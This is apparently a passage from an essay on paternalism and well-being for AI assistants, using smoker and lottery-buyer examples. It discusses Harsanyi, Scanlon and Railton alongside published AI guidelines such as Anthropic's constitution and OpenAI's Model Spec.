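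Some defenders of informed preferences support this caution. Railton thinks his account implies that people are ordinarily better judges of their own interests than others are, because they have had the most practice at learning them. Harsanyi gives free choice a value of its own. Suppose one option would produce 10 units of good and another only 8. If having a free choice is worth 3 units, choosing the lesser option is permissible, because 8 + 3 is more than 10. Harsanyi used this to argue that a utilitarian may read a novel in the evening without first proving that she couldn't be helping the poor. The same reasoning can also count against a helper's meddling. Stopping the Friday purchase would save the buyer $1.90 a week on average, but if deciding for herself is worth more than that to her, the helper would make her worse off.

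The usual reply is that people ask for some interference. A smoker who tells his flatmate to hide the cigarettes doesn't lose his liberty when the flatmate obeys. The case is harder when he asks for them back at midnight. The flatmate can look at him and remember what he said about nights like this one. A system that serves millions of people needs a rule for whether to follow the earlier request or the later one, and either rule will be wrong for some of them.

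### Happiness and other goods

All these standards are based on what people want or choose. Someone who thinks that feeling well is what matters can ignore wants and choices, and ask only whether the smoker is happier with cigarettes or without. An AI could roughly measure this by asking him every day how he feels.

Harsanyi objects that people want more than pleasant feelings. They want friends who really like them, and wouldn't settle for an illusion of friendship that felt the same. Parents make sacrifices mainly for their children's happiness and only secondarily for the pleasure of having helped. Hare, in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, even says that breaking a promise to a dying man harms him although he will never know. If he most wants someone to look after his children, his interests suffer when nobody does.

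A defender of happiness can give a simpler reason to care about the truth, which is that false beliefs tend to lead to bad outcomes. Harsanyi partly agrees, and says it is dangerous to base one's life on false assumptions. But he doesn't think the danger fully explains why we care about the truth. The dying man is also a hard case for this reply, since nothing can go badly for him afterwards.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose view Harsanyi discusses, argues that we want friendship because we understand that it is good for us, and that wanting it doesn't make it good. If Scanlon is right, a smoker's health matters even if the smoker has thought it over and doesn't care about it.

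Harsanyi replies that friendship would have no value in itself for solitary creatures who couldn't enjoy company, even if they saw that company could be useful in an emergency. He thinks friendship is good for us because of needs that nearly all humans share. He also says that Scanlon admits he has no account of what makes the things on his list valuable. A defender of Scanlon could answer that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that stopping at what people want isn't obviously better than stopping at the list.

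The practical difference may be small, because Harsanyi's list of basic human desires looks much like a list of objective goods. It includes health, knowledge, friendship, ordinary pleasures and the freedom to control one's own life. The smoker's case involves at least three of these, and they don't all favor the same choice. Harsanyi notes that people who share basic desires still rank them very differently. An AI could learn from such a list what to look for in a person's life, but not how many years of health a daily pleasure is worth.

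### A pleasant week of hoping

Suppose the Friday buyer spends six days imagining what she would do with a million dollars. She believes her chance of winning is one in a hundred thousand, and at those odds the daydreaming is worth $3 a week to her. If she knew the real odds, she would still daydream a little, but the pleasure would be worth only $1 a week. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

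| Per week | She believes the false odds | She knows the true odds |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money, on average | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Pleasure of hoping | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Price of the ticket | −$2.00 | −$2.00 |
| Total | +$1.10 | −$0.90 |

Her purchase is a mistake under Bernheim and Rangel's test. But if we judge by how she feels, a helper who explains the odds leaves her worse off by the equivalent of $1.10 a week.

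Harsanyi says that a person's own informed preferences should decide how much pleasures based on false information count. He expects most people to give these pleasures less weight than others, and to dislike being wrong about important things, though he allows for exceptions. Railton's adviser, knowing the true odds and how much she enjoys her week, might judge her an exception and want her to go on buying and never find out. Or he might know that she would hate to have been fooled, and want her to learn the truth even if it ended her daydreams.

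So hoping to win can be good for someone even if it depends partly on an error. The $1 of enjoyment that would survive knowing the odds is good by almost any standard, and the commuter who buys a ticket knowing the odds may be paying for something like it. The other $2 is in dispute. It is real enjoyment, but a buyer who overestimates her chances would lose it by learning the odds, so she can't weigh that knowledge against the enjoyment without giving up the enjoyment. It may also do harm that the table leaves out, for instance if she saves nothing for old age because she expects to win.

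Researchers could at least measure the two parts by telling a random half of the buyers the true odds, then asking all of them each day how much they had enjoyed thinking about the draw. The result wouldn't show whether the pleasure that depends on the mistake should count.

### Rules for an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. Its reasons are that people construct their preferences from values such as honesty or loyalty, that a ranking of options leaves out what those values mean, and that some values can't be placed on a single scale. The paper proposes that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

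People already follow standards that depend on their role. A tobacconist does nothing wrong by selling a packet to Jack if he is an adult, but a doctor who saw him smoking and kept quiet would be neglecting her job. Neither needs a theory of Jack's true preferences. One can object that this leaves the question to whoever writes the role's standards, and that professions have often been paternalistic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that people who disagree about the good life may still agree on how an assistant should behave. But nobody has settled whether a general assistant is more like the tobacconist or the doctor, and for now the companies that make assistants are writing the standards.

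Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The constitution asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions, and to consider their long-term wellbeing as well as what they want at the moment. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only himself, Claude should generally lean towards letting him decide. The constitution also warns against flattery and against encouraging people to depend on Claude when this doesn't serve them. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a man who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if he has said that he wants to improve, Claude should treat him differently.

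What a person would prefer *on reflection* is close to what Harsanyi meant by true preferences, and Claude has to guess at both because it can't wait for the person to reflect. The guess is easy if Jack has told Claude that he is trying to quit, but much harder with the contented 25-year-old smoker.

Lawfare quotes a comparison from the constitution, in which Claude is like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. The comparison works well for a client whose extension might fall on the neighbours, but it is less help with an 80-year-old client who wants a steep staircase in his own house, where the main risk is to him.

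OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which OpenAI says has changed substantially since the first version in 2024. Describing an earlier version, OpenAI said that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm to the user or others. Mill would have counted only harm to others. If harm to the user also counts, somebody has to decide what harms him and when that harm outweighs what he asked for. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on people's ties to the rest of the world, which tells its models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

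Anthropic says that its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though Claude's answers may not always live up to it. If the Friday buyer asks an assistant which numbers to pick, rules like these would allow it to suggest six, but to be honest it would have to add that no choice of numbers improves her chances. The rules don't clearly settle whether it should also tell her, unasked, that the chance is one in ten million.
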